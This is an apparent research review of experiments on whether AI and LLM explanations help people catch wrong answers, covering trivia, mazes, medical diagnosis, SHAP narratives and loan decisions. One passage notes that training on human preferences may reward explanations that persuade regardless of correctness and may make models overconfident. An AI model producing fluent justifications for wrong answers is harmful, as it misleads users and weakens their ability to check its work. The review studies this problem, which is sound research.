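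Wrong verdicts made people believe false headlines more and true headlines less, and adding an explanation strengthened both effects. Explanations for false headlines were less persuasive when the verdict did not follow from the reasons given, so people were responding partly to the content. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a headline's topic were not reliably protected from being misled. The trivia part of the experiment is weaker because Danry and colleagues list a true explanation, that an aircraft's black box is bright orange, as deceptive.

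Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, asked 205 people to rate their trust in 40 answers, 30 of which were wrong and had misleading explanations. After each rating, participants chose what their trust was based on. When they chose the explanation, they trusted wrong answers almost as much as right ones, with average ratings of 4.53 and 4.59 out of 7. When they chose their own knowledge, the averages were 4.47 for wrong answers and 5.76 for right ones. Participants trusted right answers more than wrong ones on easy questions, but trusted wrong answers slightly more on hard questions.

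Fan and colleagues did not include a comparison group without explanations, so they cannot tell how much of this trust the explanations caused. They also measured how much trust people reported, not what people did with the answers. But their results agree with Kim and colleagues' ratings, in which justifications for right and wrong answers scored almost the same. Readers who have only the explanation to judge by seem to learn little from it about whether the answer is right.

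### Why explanations make wrong answers convincing

Kim and colleagues suggest that people who lack the time or knowledge to evaluate an argument judge it by superficial qualities such as fluency. This is often reasonable with human authors, who usually struggle to write smoothly and in detail about subjects they know nothing about. Such qualities are a poor guide with LLMs, which are fluent even when wrong. The similar ratings for right and wrong justifications fit this theory, but none of these experiments changed a text's fluency without changing its content. The weak effect of the extreme style suggests that more elaborate rhetoric does not always make people rely on an answer more.

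A second possibility is that people put little effort into reading explanations, and response times give some support for this. Adding an explanation lengthened the average response by about 2 seconds when Theta was right and 10 seconds when it was wrong. The explanation of the right answer to the Brazil question is about 80 words long, which would take most adults around 20 seconds to read. Participants must have skimmed the explanations or spent less time thinking through the question on their own.

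Low effort cannot be the whole reason, though. Payments in Marcoccia and colleagues' study led participants to consult the AI less and override it more, yet most of their answers were still wrong. Even a motivated reader who doesn't know which car a film character drives cannot work it out from a confident sentence about a Fiat. Extra effort helps more when the text contains something to check, such as two population figures and a claim about their ratio.

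Training on human preferences may add to the problem, since it rewards explanations that seem convincing whether the answer is right or wrong. Across right and wrong answers, Kim and colleagues' participants rated justification highest for responses with both an explanation and sources, at an average of 5.7 out of 7. Responses with only sources averaged 4.2, although participants rejected wrong answers most often with these. A model trained to earn high ratings would therefore add explanations, and users would catch fewer errors.

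*Justified or Just Convincing* (2026) cites Ibrahim and colleagues' argument that training on human feedback also makes models more overconfident. The paper proposes directly measuring how well a justification helps readers tell right answers from wrong ones. It finds that improving this requires information that suits the subject and comes from outside the model, which is consistent with the benefit of sources in Kim and colleagues' experiment.

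### Would more accurate models change the results?

Theta was wrong half the time, and the AI in Marcoccia and colleagues' study was almost always wrong. Current models make fewer mistakes. When Marcoccia and colleagues also put their questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, the models were often right, although all three got the question about the film character's car wrong.

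The acceptance rates from Kim and colleagues' experiment make it possible to estimate how people would do with a better model. The table shows the share of decisions that would be correct if people accepted right and wrong answers as often as they did in the experiment:

| What comes with the answer | Model right 50% of the time | Model right 90% of the time | Model right 98% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
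| Neither explanation nor sources | 44.5% | 62.7% | 66.3% |
| Explanation only | 47.7% | 72.1% | 77.0% |
| Sources only | 52.6% | 69.2% | 72.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 51.5% | 74.2% | 78.8% |
| Accepting every answer | 50% | 90% | 98% |

Sources alone give the best result for a model that is right half the time. Once the model is right more than about 57% of the time, explanations and sources together do better, because people accept more of its right answers. In 1,000 answers from a model that is right 98% of the time, adding explanations to bare answers would lead people to accept about 108 more right answers and only one more wrong one. That would be worthwhile unless accepting a wrong answer did more than 100 times as much harm as rejecting a right one. But nearly all of the benefit comes from people accepting answers more readily, and accepting every answer would do even better.

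The estimate probably exaggerates the benefit for everyday questions. Kim and colleagues chose facts that surprise people, so there were many right answers that participants might doubt without an explanation. In their think-aloud study, where the questions were more ordinary, participants accepted 33 of ChatGPT's 34 right answers, which left almost no room for improvement. They needed help with the nine wrong answers they also accepted.

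Marusich and colleagues' results are another reason for caution. At the rates from Kim and colleagues' experiment, explanations would raise accuracy by about six percentage points for a model that is right 70% of the time, but Marusich and colleagues found no significant change. One likely reason is that their explanations only interpreted details participants could already see. Participants also learned after each decision whether they had been right, which may have taught them when to follow the AI even without explanations.

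Users who rarely catch a model making mistakes may accept more of its wrong answers. A stronger model's mistakes may also be harder to spot, because its explanations are less likely to contradict themselves, for example by stating that two thirds of a continent's people live in Brazil and then giving figures that show otherwise. Marusich and colleagues compared GPT-4o's explanations with new ones from GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Automated measures of tone and persuasiveness varied with the style of explanation in much the same way for all three models, so they do not expect newer models to produce very different results. However, those measures do not measure whether a reader would find the mistake in a newer model's explanation, and they have not yet tested the new explanations on people.

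## When do explanations improve decisions?

Written explanations made participants in Kim and colleagues' study more willing to accept an AI's answers, whether right or wrong, yet on law school questions explanations have also helped people recover from an AI's mistakes. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) proposes a theory that might account for both results: an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person check the AI's answer. Checking must also take less effort than solving the problem from scratch, or the person gains nothing from the AI's help.

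### Checking an answer and solving the problem

Suppose someone asks whether 8,633 is a prime number, and a chatbot answers no. To confirm this by hand, the person would have to try dividing by 2, 3, 5 and so on, testing 23 primes without success before reaching 89. If the chatbot adds that 89 × 97 = 8,633, the person can confirm the answer with a single multiplication, without having to trust the chatbot or know how it found the factors.

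Fok and Weld give the example of an AI that reports there is a way through a maze and highlights a path. Finding a path may mean exploring every dead end, but anyone can trace the highlighted one and see whether it crosses a wall. They compare this with NP-complete problems in computer science, whose solutions are quick to check but seem to take impractically long to find.

Some checks can show that an answer is right but not that it is wrong. If the chatbot had offered 87 and 99 as factors of 8,633, the reader would multiply them, get 8,613, and know that the explanation was wrong, but 8,633 might still have other factors. Similarly, a path that crosses a wall doesn't prove that the maze has no exit.

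A small change to the question can also make an explanation much less helpful. Suppose the maze has three exits and the AI has to say which is nearest. Fok and Weld predict that highlighting the path to the AI's chosen exit would not help much, because the reader would still have to find the shortest routes to the other two. Highlighting the shortest path to each exit would help, because the reader could compare their lengths.

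If people could check every answer perfectly, they would accept the right ones and work out the rest themselves. With *a* as the AI's accuracy and *p* as the person's accuracy alone,

accuracy together = *a* + (1 − *a*)*p*

Fok and Weld imagine an AI that labels images correctly only 10% of the time. Someone who is right 80% of the time alone would be right 82% of the time with its help, and someone who is right 50% of the time would reach 55%. The only downside for them of using even such a poor AI would be the time they spent checking its answers.

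Most explanations don't let users verify the AI's answer. In one of Fok and Weld's examples, a film reviewer praises the special effects but concludes that the film was terrible. The AI classifies the review as positive and highlights the praise. The highlights may accurately show what influenced the AI, but they don't reveal that the classification is wrong. By contrast, if a user asks where Albert Einstein was born, a highlighted sentence from a trusted source saying he was born in Ulm is enough to verify the answer.

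On this view, an explanation's faithfulness matters little for a single decision. But Fok and Weld accept that faithful explanations can help people learn over time what an AI is good at, and that developers need them to find faults in a model.

### The experiments behind the hypothesis

Fok and Weld had both worked on an earlier experiment with a puzzling result, reported in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021). At the time, many studies had found that people made better decisions when an AI explained its recommendations. Bansal and colleagues noticed that the AI in these studies was usually much more accurate than the people. In one study, people identified fake hotel reviews with 51.1% accuracy alone and 74.6% with help, while the AI alone reached 87.0%. Anything that made people follow such an AI more often would have raised their accuracy.

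Bansal and colleagues removed this advantage by choosing questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 people for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive, doing the same for book reviews, and answering law school admission questions. Every group with AI help saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence. Some groups also saw highlighted words in the reviews or, for the law school questions, short arguments written by people. Participants could earn a bonus for high accuracy, which gave them a reason to do more than copy the AI.

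On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI was right 84% of the time. Together they were right 89% of the time when people saw the AI's recommendation and confidence, and 88% when the AI also highlighted the words that supported its choice. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the tasks. For beer reviews and law school questions, explaining the AI's chosen answer raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, so the two effects roughly canceled out.

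The book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong, people who saw explanations did about 5% better than those who saw only its confidence. Most people could spot these mistakes unaided, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants learned from them to trust the AI less. In *The effects of explanations on automation bias*, Vered, Livni and colleagues (2023) found that explanations in a strategy game and a simulated radiology task didn't reduce people's tendency to accept wrong automated advice, and sometimes increased it.

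Fok and Weld looked for a pattern in 29 results from studies of this kind. They judged that the explanations let people check the AI's answer in only five, including results on mazes and trivia questions. In all five, the person and the AI together did better than either alone. Of the other 24 results, 21 showed no such gain. The remaining three, which include two of the tasks from Bansal and colleagues, did show a gain, but people did equally well without the explanations.

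### Changing the cost of a check

This pattern might have other causes, since the 29 results came from different tasks, people and AI systems. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, instead varied the effort of checking within a single task. They propose that people weigh this effort against the benefit of being right, and rely on the AI when checking doesn't seem worthwhile.

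In five experiments, a total of 731 people had to pick the true exit of a maze from four options. In most of the experiments, a simulated AI suggested the right exit 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's path highlighted, and it went through a wall whenever the AI was wrong.

Highlighted paths reduced overreliance in mazes of 50 by 50 squares but made no measurable difference in 10-by-10 mazes, which people could easily solve on their own. Vasconcelos and colleagues had expected a reduction in 25-by-25 mazes too, but didn't find one.

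They then made the explanations harder or easier to use. Some participants received the path as written directions ("left, up, right"), which they had to follow on the maze step by step. These participants accepted wrong suggestions about as often as people who received no explanation. Another group saw a path that turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of these 15 people accepted a wrong suggestion. People also relied on wrong suggestions less when a correct answer earned 50 cents instead of one cent.

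These experiments are the best evidence for the hypothesis because Vasconcelos and colleagues controlled how much effort checking took and preregistered most of their predictions. But mazes are an unusually favorable case, because every wrong explanation contained a visible fault and participants only had to know that a path can't cross a wall. In Kim and colleagues' study, most explanations for wrong answers had no fault that a reader could see without knowing the facts.

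Explanations may also help by making people put in more effort, which the hypothesis doesn't cover. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025), 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network whose links had different lengths. Partial explanations reduced their reliance on incorrect suggestions. An incomplete path takes at least as much work to check as a complete one, so easier checking cannot explain the result. Filling in the gap may have made people think about the problem for themselves.

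### Visual puzzles and logic questions

In *The Persuasion Paradox*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested LLM explanations on two very different kinds of reasoning task, visual puzzles and logic questions. In the visual puzzles, participants saw a three-by-three grid of shapes with one panel missing and chose the panel that completed the pattern. The logic questions came from material for the US law school admission test.

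The first experiment used the visual puzzles and separated the effect of the AI's answer from that of its explanation. The 27 participants, all master's students, chose an answer alone, then saw the AI's choice, then an explanation, and could change their answer each time. The explanation was either a few lines of text from Claude 3.7 Sonnet or a heat map of the areas that had most affected an image-recognition model. On average, participants were right 37.0% of the time alone, 49.8% after seeing the AI's choice and 48.8% after the explanation. Their confidence on a five-point scale barely changed when they saw the AI's choice (3.66 before, 3.61 after) but rose to 3.81 with the explanation.

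The explanations did not improve accuracy, even for participants who had received a wrong suggestion. When the AI was wrong, participants were right in 33.7% of cases both before and after the explanation, and when it was right, their accuracy fell from 64.8% to 62.0%. The experiment had so few participants that it could have missed a modest effect in either direction.

The second and third experiments compared kinds of support, with 20 students in each group and ten problems per student. The AI was right on six of the ten. In the group that saw probabilities, the display gave the AI's probability for every answer option. The table shows the share of final answers that were correct:

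| What participants saw | Visual puzzles (100 people) | Logic questions (80 people) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 24.6% | Not tested |
| AI's answer only | 53.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and LLM explanation | 57.0% | 72.5% |
| Answer and heat map | 55.0% | Not tested |
| Answer and expert explanation | Not tested | 55.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 60.5% | 47.0% |

On the visual puzzles, no addition brought a significant improvement over the AI's answer alone. People with LLM explanations accepted 84.2% of right answers but found the correct solution in only 16.2% of cases where the AI was wrong. With probabilities, the figures were 75.8% and 37.5%. Each group faced only 80 wrong answers, so the gap in recovery amounts to 13 correct solutions against 30, and the differences in recovery were not statistically significant (p = .055). Probabilities may also have helped by pointing people to the AI's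 second choice among the eight options, which has little to do with judging the AI.

Cohen and colleagues also calculated how often a simple rule would have been right: use the AI's answer when its first choice was more than 10 percentage points ahead of its second, and otherwise use the participant's. The rule would have been right 69.5% of the time. They applied it afterwards to the answers of the 20 people who had seen probabilities, so it still needs a test with new participants.

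On the logic questions, LLM explanations helped participants both when the AI was right and when it was wrong. With explanations, participants accepted 89.2% of the AI's right answers, compared with 62.5% when they saw only its choice. When the AI was wrong, they answered correctly 47.5% of the time with explanations and 27.5% without. Their overall accuracy with explanations was 72.5%, well above the AI's 60%, which few experiments with explanations have achieved.

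Cohen and colleagues first presented these results as a "persuasion paradox", in which fluent explanations raise confidence and reliance without reliably improving accuracy. The results on the logic questions never fitted that description, and participants' ratings didn't fit it well either. Participants rated probabilities as clearer than LLM explanations on the visual puzzles, and LLM explanations as clearer on the logic questions. In both cases, accuracy was also higher with the support they rated clearer. The revised paper, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, drops the paradox and concludes that designers should match the support to the task.

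The groups also saw different models' answers to the visual puzzles, with Claude answering for the LLM explanation group and the image-recognition model for the heat map and probability groups. To keep each AI at 60% accuracy, Cohen and colleagues chose ten puzzles separately for each group. Some of the difference in recovery could therefore be because one model's mistakes were easier to notice. ChatGPT-5 wrote the explanations for the logic questions, so comparing the two tasks also means comparing an older model with a newer one. The participants were all university students in science and engineering, who may handle formal arguments better than most chatbot users.

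### Does checkability explain the results or only fit them?

The hypothesis is easy to fit to these experiments. A reader can compare an argument about a logic question with the words of the question, but has to match a verbal account of a visual puzzle to shapes on a grid. Cohen and colleagues suggest a similar reason for their results. Vasconcelos and colleagues' written directions were also hard to match to a picture, and they didn't help either.

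But Fok and Weld had classified the written arguments for Bansal and colleagues' law school questions as explanations that do not allow checking. Based on that classification, one would have expected LLM explanations to fail on Cohen and colleagues' logic questions. The visual puzzles also fit the hypothesis poorly. Given an explanation that each row has one more triangle than the row above, counting the triangles to check it seems easier than discovering the rule.

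One possible reply is that the LLM explanations probably gave participants material for comparing all four answer options, because Cohen and colleagues' prompt asked ChatGPT-5 for a sentence or two about each. That resembles the maze with three exits, where Fok and Weld predicted that people would need to see every route. Bansal and colleagues, who had prepared the expert explanations for their own study, instead wrote an argument for each wrong option, so a participant who received a wrong answer could also receive a good-sounding case for it. This difference might be why the LLM explanations did better than the experts'. The benefit could therefore have come from considering the alternatives, whether or not the text made any single claim easier to check.

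The hypothesis that explanations help when they make answers easier to check is hard to test after the fact, because someone can always find a hidden difficulty when an explanation fails and an easy check when it succeeds. Fok and Weld also knew the results of the 29 comparisons when they decided which explanations allowed checking. A stricter test would measure the effort of checking beforehand. Researchers would record the time and accuracy of one group solving the problems unaided and of another judging whether given explanations were sound. They would then use the hypothesis to predict which explanations help a third group make decisions. Vasconcelos and colleagues came close to this with mazes, but for text from LLMs, checkability remains a plausible interpretation of results that were already known.

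### Does expertise protect people?

Checking an explanation usually requires knowledge of the subject. If an explanation mentions a shadow on a scan, a radiologist can check whether it is there, but most patients can't. If the hypothesis is right, experts should benefit more from explanations than laypeople, at least within their own field.

Giving experts access to an LLM does not guarantee better decisions. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) found no significant improvement over conventional resources in a trial with 50 physicians. Other trials have deliberately put mistakes into the advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) describes one with doctors whose training should have made them unusually alert to such mistakes. According to a summary in NEJM Clinician,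 *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, the 44 participants had completed a 20-hour course on using AI. They worked through six fictitious cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT, which about 70% did. Those whose suggestions contained serious planted errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those who got error-free suggestions. Because both groups had access to the AI, the gap combines any harm from bad advice with any benefit from good advice.

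Experience seems to reduce overreliance on AI but not eliminate it. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. The first ten suggestions were all right, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the AI was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Another review, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026), reports that people defer to an AI more when its output is harder to check independently, as one would expect when checking takes more effort.

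Showing doctors a model's reasoning has had mixed results. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025), physicians diagnosed cases of rare blood disease, then saw an LLM's answer and later its chain of thought. When the LLM's response was biased, their diagnoses often stayed the same or got worse, and seeing the chain of thought didn't reduce this effect. The estimates are extremely imprecise, so a benefit is still possible.

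The most favorable evidence comes from Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 patients from a short description and one or more scans. One group worked without an LLM. The others received from GPT-4 a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of the five most likely diagnoses with brief justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

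Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were more accurate than those without an LLM by 12.2 percentage points, and more accurate than those who saw only a diagnosis by 7.2 points. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped physicians find and correct the model's errors. This table shows how often radiologists' diagnoses matched GPT-4's first choice, depending on whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct:

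| Format | Both right | Diagnosis right, explanation wrong | Diagnosis wrong, explanation right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little explanation | 90.1% | 81.2% | 25.0% | 30.6% |
| List of five diagnoses | 87.7% | 75.0% | 63.3% | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 90.8% | 94.0% | No cases | 30.4% |

Radiologists rejected wrong diagnoses far more often when they saw step-by-step reasoning than when they saw a list of five possible diagnoses. But they followed wrong diagnoses about as often with the reasoning as with a diagnosis alone. They also followed right diagnoses slightly more often when the reasoning was faulty than when it was sound, which suggests they were not checking it closely.

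Some of the gain may have come from better advice. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75% when it gave a plain diagnosis. The advantage of step-by-step reasoning remained statistically significant after Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for this difference. It was no longer significant when they kept only cases where GPT-4 was equally accurate in every format, but this also removed many cases where the format could have made a difference.

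GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any of the groups of radiologists. Fok and Weld argue that when an AI is more accurate than its user, it can be reasonable for the user to accept advice they can't check. In their example, a person is right 60% of the time and an AI is right 99.999% of the time. If the person is uncertain, they should follow the AI, even though the usual definition would count accepting one of its rare wrong answers as overreliance. GPT-4 was right only 80% of the time, and a radiologist who can recognize some of its errors has good reason to keep looking for them.

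Experts can check an LLM's responses well in some settings. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* (2026) reports a randomized trial in which general cardiologists found clinically significant hallucinations (invented details) in 6.5% of responses from an LLM called AMIE. It also reports that cardiologists caught most hallucinations, and that assessments made with AMIE's help contained fewer errors overall. One hallucination was a feature of a heart scan that the scan report didn't explicitly mention. A cardiologist with the report at hand can check such a claim quickly, but checking a judgment about what the findings mean may take as long as making the diagnosis.

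Doctors may also do better if something directs their attention to doubtful cases. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two physicians with AI training worked through six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. In three of the cases, the advice contained serious planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light and a numerical rating of the advice, averaged from three other LLMs. Their diagnostic reasoning scores were 7.6 percentage points higher than those of physicians who saw only the advice (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The ratings gave some indication of which advice might be wrong but no reasons, so physicians still had to find the errors themselves.

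## Does it help to have a language model explain SHAP and similar outputs?

In most of the medical experiments, an LLM gave both the diagnosis and the reasons for it. Many banks, hospitals and factories instead use smaller predictive models that return only a number or a label. An LLM can then put the reasons for such a prediction into prose, as in the spam filter example.

### From a prediction to a paragraph

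*Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) describes the usual procedure. A trained model makes a prediction, and software calculates a SHAP value for each input feature. The software keeps the features with the largest values and puts them into a prompt with some background on the task. An LLM then turns the prompt into a narrative explanation.

In *Explingo*, Zytek, Pido and colleagues (2024) give an example from a model that predicts house prices. Their prompt lists each feature with its value and SHAP contribution, such as a living area of 2,090 square feet (16,382.07) and a second floor of 983 square feet (16,216.99). The LLM then writes that the living area raises the predicted price by about $16,400 and the second floor by about $16,200.

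Errors can enter at every stage, as these invented examples about the same house show:

| Stage | What can go wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | The model is wrong | The house has a damp basement, which is not in the data, and sells for much less |
| SHAP values | Related features share the credit | Living area and number of rooms each look less important than house size really is to the model |
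| Selection of features | The prompt leaves out small contributions that add up | Ten omitted features together lower the price by $20,000 |
| Reporting by the LLM | The text gives a wrong value or direction | The LLM writes that the second floor lowers the price |
| Interpretation by the LLM | The text adds a reason that the scores do not contain | The LLM writes that families pay more for extra bedrooms |
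| Reading | The user takes a fact about the model for a fact about the world | The owner of a similar house builds a second floor, expecting to gain $16,200 |

Software can catch some of these errors. *How good is my story?* (2024) uses a second LLM to extract a narrative's claims about each feature and compares them with the SHAP table. The table cannot confirm the reasons that the first LLM added, so the paper explores indirect measures such as perplexity, which measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model. But a reason can have low perplexity because it sounds ordinary, even if the predictive model did not use it.

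### XAIstories and its readers

One of the first systems of this kind was XAIstories, which Martens, Hinns and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models*. They give GPT-4 a description of the dataset, an explanation of how SHAP works, the prediction and the SHAP values, and ask it for a "plausible, fluent story" of at most eight sentences about why the model could have made that prediction. They also tell GPT-4 whether the prediction was correct, which nobody would know when using the system to make a real decision.

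The paper includes a story about a loan applicant whom the model rejected. GPT-4 wrote that the applicant lived in "their own house", although the table of features lists the housing as rented. It also called savings of less than 100 Deutsche Marks "significant". A reader could catch both mistakes by checking the table, but would otherwise get a false picture of the applicant.

In a survey, 66 people without data science training found the stories convincing in 93.2% of cases. Among 36 data scientists, who also saw the SHAP values, the figure was 77.8%. Five of the data scientists objected that the stories made assumptions that might not be correct, and one described a story as "postulating beyond the facts".

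Another survey tested whether 68 laypeople understood explanations of a model's credit decisions. When they had to pick the best one-sentence summary of the model's reasons, 83.8% answered correctly with a story and 33.8% with a SHAP chart. This question favored the stories, because the prompt had told GPT-4 to end each one with a summary. But when participants had to predict how changes in two features would affect the decision, they also did better with stories (64.7% correct) than with SHAP charts (48.5%), which suggests that the charts were hard to read.

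The last question asked participants to make the credit decision themselves. Their decisions matched the model's 44.1% of the time, both with stories and with charts. The survey shows that stories make the model's reasons easier to grasp, but it did not record whether participants' decisions were right, so it does not show that stories improve decisions, which Martens and colleagues suggest they may do.

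### Explingo's automatic grader

Explingo adds a check before anyone reads the narrative. A "narrator" (GPT-4o) writes the narrative, imitating a few samples from the user, and a separate "grader" (also GPT-4o) scores it for accuracy, completeness and fluency. A formula scores its length. If the total is too low, the system can show the ordinary chart instead.

To test the grader, Zytek and colleagues wrote 50 narratives, 16 of them with errors in the values or in the direction of an effect. The grader's ratings matched their accuracy labels in 96% of cases, missing one faulty narrative and rejecting one accurate one. It did worse on other material. In a mushroom dataset, the narrator correctly reported that a mushroom's lack of odor and broad gills had raised its predicted chance of being poisonous, but the grader marked this as inaccurate. In one set of narratives about infected PDF files,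 it failed every text for accuracy, probably because phrases like "the larger file size" make a comparison that the grader had no data to check.

There was also a tradeoff between style and accuracy. With the basic prompt and no samples to imitate, the narrator's texts received full marks for accuracy but low marks for fluency and length. With five handwritten samples, the average accuracy grade fell to 3.1 out of 4, though grading errors may explain some of that drop.

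The accuracy grade measures only whether a narrative matches the SHAP values. If the model classified a deadly mushroom as edible, a narrative that correctly listed the features behind this mistake would still count as accurate.

*LLMs for XAI* (Zytek, Pidò and Veeramachaneni, 2024) reports a pilot study in which 20 people saw explanations of house price and student performance predictions as both narratives and bar charts. Twelve preferred the narratives overall and four preferred the charts. Participants also agreed more strongly that the narratives helped them know when to trust the algorithm (an average rating of 3.86 out of 5, against 3.09 for the charts), but the study did not test whether they could actually tell when to trust it.

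### TalkToModel: questions instead of stories

Slack, Krishna and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel*, present a chat system that can answer follow-up questions, which a fixed paragraph can't. A user might ask how important body mass index is to a model's diabetes predictions. A language model translates the question into a command, other software runs the command, and the result goes into a prewritten template.

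The language model doesn't write the reply, so it can't add invented reasons, but it can still misread the question. The best version produced exactly the right command for 63.5% to 76.8% of test questions, depending on the dataset. This was less of a problem in the user study, where the system failed to resolve only six of more than 1,000 messages.

The study compared TalkToModel with a dashboard, a set of charts and menus that offers similar analyses. Participants were 45 health care workers, nearly all without machine learning experience, and 13 people with graduate-level training in it. Each answered ten multiple-choice questions, five with each tool:

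| | Dashboard | TalkToModel |
|---|---|---|
| Health care workers: correct, of questions answered | 66.1% | 91.8% |
| Machine learning group: correct, of questions answered | 62.5% | 100% |
| Median time per question | 159 seconds | 76 seconds |

About 73% of the health care workers said they would be more likely to use TalkToModel than the dashboard. Only seven of the 13 people in the machine learning group agreed, even though they had made no mistakes with it. One wrote that they would rather look at the data themselves than get an answer within seconds.

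These are large gains, but the questions were about the model, such as whether glucose mattered more than age to a particular prediction. Someone can answer that correctly and still not know whether the patient has diabetes. TalkToModel can also describe the kinds of cases the model tends to get wrong, which comes closer to the user's problem. In an example conversation about patients over 30, it identifies a group of 53, defined partly by body mass index and glucose level, for whom 62.3% of the predictions were wrong. A doctor who knew this would have good reason to doubt a prediction for a similar patient. That patient's SHAP values would not provide this warning, because they contain no record of past errors.

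### What can a rise in perceived trust show?

Recent models can also explain a chart from its image. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol seven visualizations, including SHAP plots, a LIME chart and a heat map of a faulty circuit board, with some context about each model. The LLM wrote a short six-part text for each visualization, including how to read the chart and what it meant in that instance.

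The 128 participants saw all seven visualizations twice, once with the texts and once without, in an order that varied between people. They answered one question about how well they understood the model and one about how far they trusted its prediction. On five-point scales, perceived understanding rose from 3.61 to 3.96 with the texts, and perceived trust rose from 3.76 to 4.01. Both ratings rose for every visualization, though the increase in trust was not significant for one of them. People who rarely used explanation tools gained the most.

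Only 75 participants passed all the attention and honesty checks, but their results were almost the same as the full group's. An earlier run with 63 other people and texts by GPT-4o produced similar gains (0.43 and 0.30), so the effect does not depend on a single LLM.

The trust ratings could be useful to a company whose staff refuse to use an accurate model. They don't show whether the texts helped people judge which predictions to trust, because the experiment did not compare trust in right and wrong predictions. To apply Jacovi, Miller and colleagues' test for warranted trust, one could repeat the experiment with a model secretly made worse and see whether the texts raised trust just as much.

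Some of the texts also gave people a reason to trust the system that had little to do with understanding the chart. The prompt asked the LLM to include any available improvements in accuracy. In the text about the circuit board, participants read that such heat maps had raised inspectors' detection of defects from 82% to 93%. This helps people judge whether the tool is generally worth using, but it doesn't show that the board in the picture is faulty.

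Nearly all of the increase in trust was statistically associated with the increase in perceived understanding. Truss and colleagues suggest that the texts may have helped people understand, or may have only created an illusion of understanding by sounding logical. A comprehension test could have distinguished between these possibilities, but the experiment did not include one.

### Loan decisions with five interfaces

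He and colleagues measured how people used an AI's predictions in an experiment on loan decisions. Each of the 306 participants judged ten applicants from 11 features, first alone and then with a prediction from the AI, which was right 70% of the time. The participants were split into five conditions of about 61 people each.

The control group saw only the prediction. A second group had a dashboard with five kinds of explanation, including SHAP values, the smallest change that would reverse the prediction, and a tool for trying out different inputs. A third group got the same explanations from a chatbot with fixed menus. A fourth used a version of this chatbot that also drew attention to the features each person had named as most important to their own decision. The researchers hoped this would make people compare their reasons with the AI's. In the fifth group, people could type any question,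 and a GPT-4 agent chose an explanation and put it into words. The table gives average scores:

| Interface | Agreement with the AI | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance | Accuracy | Minutes spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 0.74 | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 22 |
| Dashboard | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.65 | 34 |
| Menu chatbot | 0.89 | 0.60 | 0.23 | 0.67 | 52 |
| Menu chatbot with the user's own reasons | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.64 | 45 |
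| LLM agent | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.11 | 0.63 | 62 |

All four interfaces significantly raised agreement with the AI and lowered relative self-reliance, the share of cases in which people kept their own correct answer despite wrong advice. The differences in accuracy were not significant (p = 0.059). People with the LLM agent spent nearly three times as long on the study as those who saw only the predictions.

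Each person saw only three wrong predictions, so the self-reliance scores rest on very few decisions. The averages for agreement and accuracy offer a check that uses all ten. With two possible answers and an AI that is right 70% of the time,

share of wrong predictions accepted = (agreement − accuracy + 0.3) ÷ 0.6

share of right predictions accepted = (agreement + accuracy − 0.3) ÷ 1.4

By this calculation, people who saw only the prediction accepted about 76% of right predictions and 70% of wrong ones. The figures were 86% and 85% with the dashboard, 90% and 87% with the menu chatbot, and 87% and 93% with the LLM agent. The dashboard and the menu chatbot made people more willing to accept predictions, right or wrong. With the LLM agent, people seem to have accepted wrong predictions slightly more often than right ones.

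It is less clear that the LLM itself made matters worse. Relative self-reliance was significantly lower with the LLM agent than with the dashboard, but not significantly lower than with either menu chatbot. He and colleagues also added the LLM condition as a follow-up, outside their preregistered plan.

Trust ratings would not have revealed the problem. Users of the LLM agent agreed with the AI as often as users of the other three interfaces did, yet they tended to report slightly less trust, although the differences in trust were not significant.

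### The illusion of explanatory depth

He and colleagues suggest that the interfaces created an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people believe they understand how something works in more detail than they do. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described this illusion in 2002. They asked people how well they understood everyday devices such as zippers, then had them write out a full explanation. Afterward, people rated their understanding lower.

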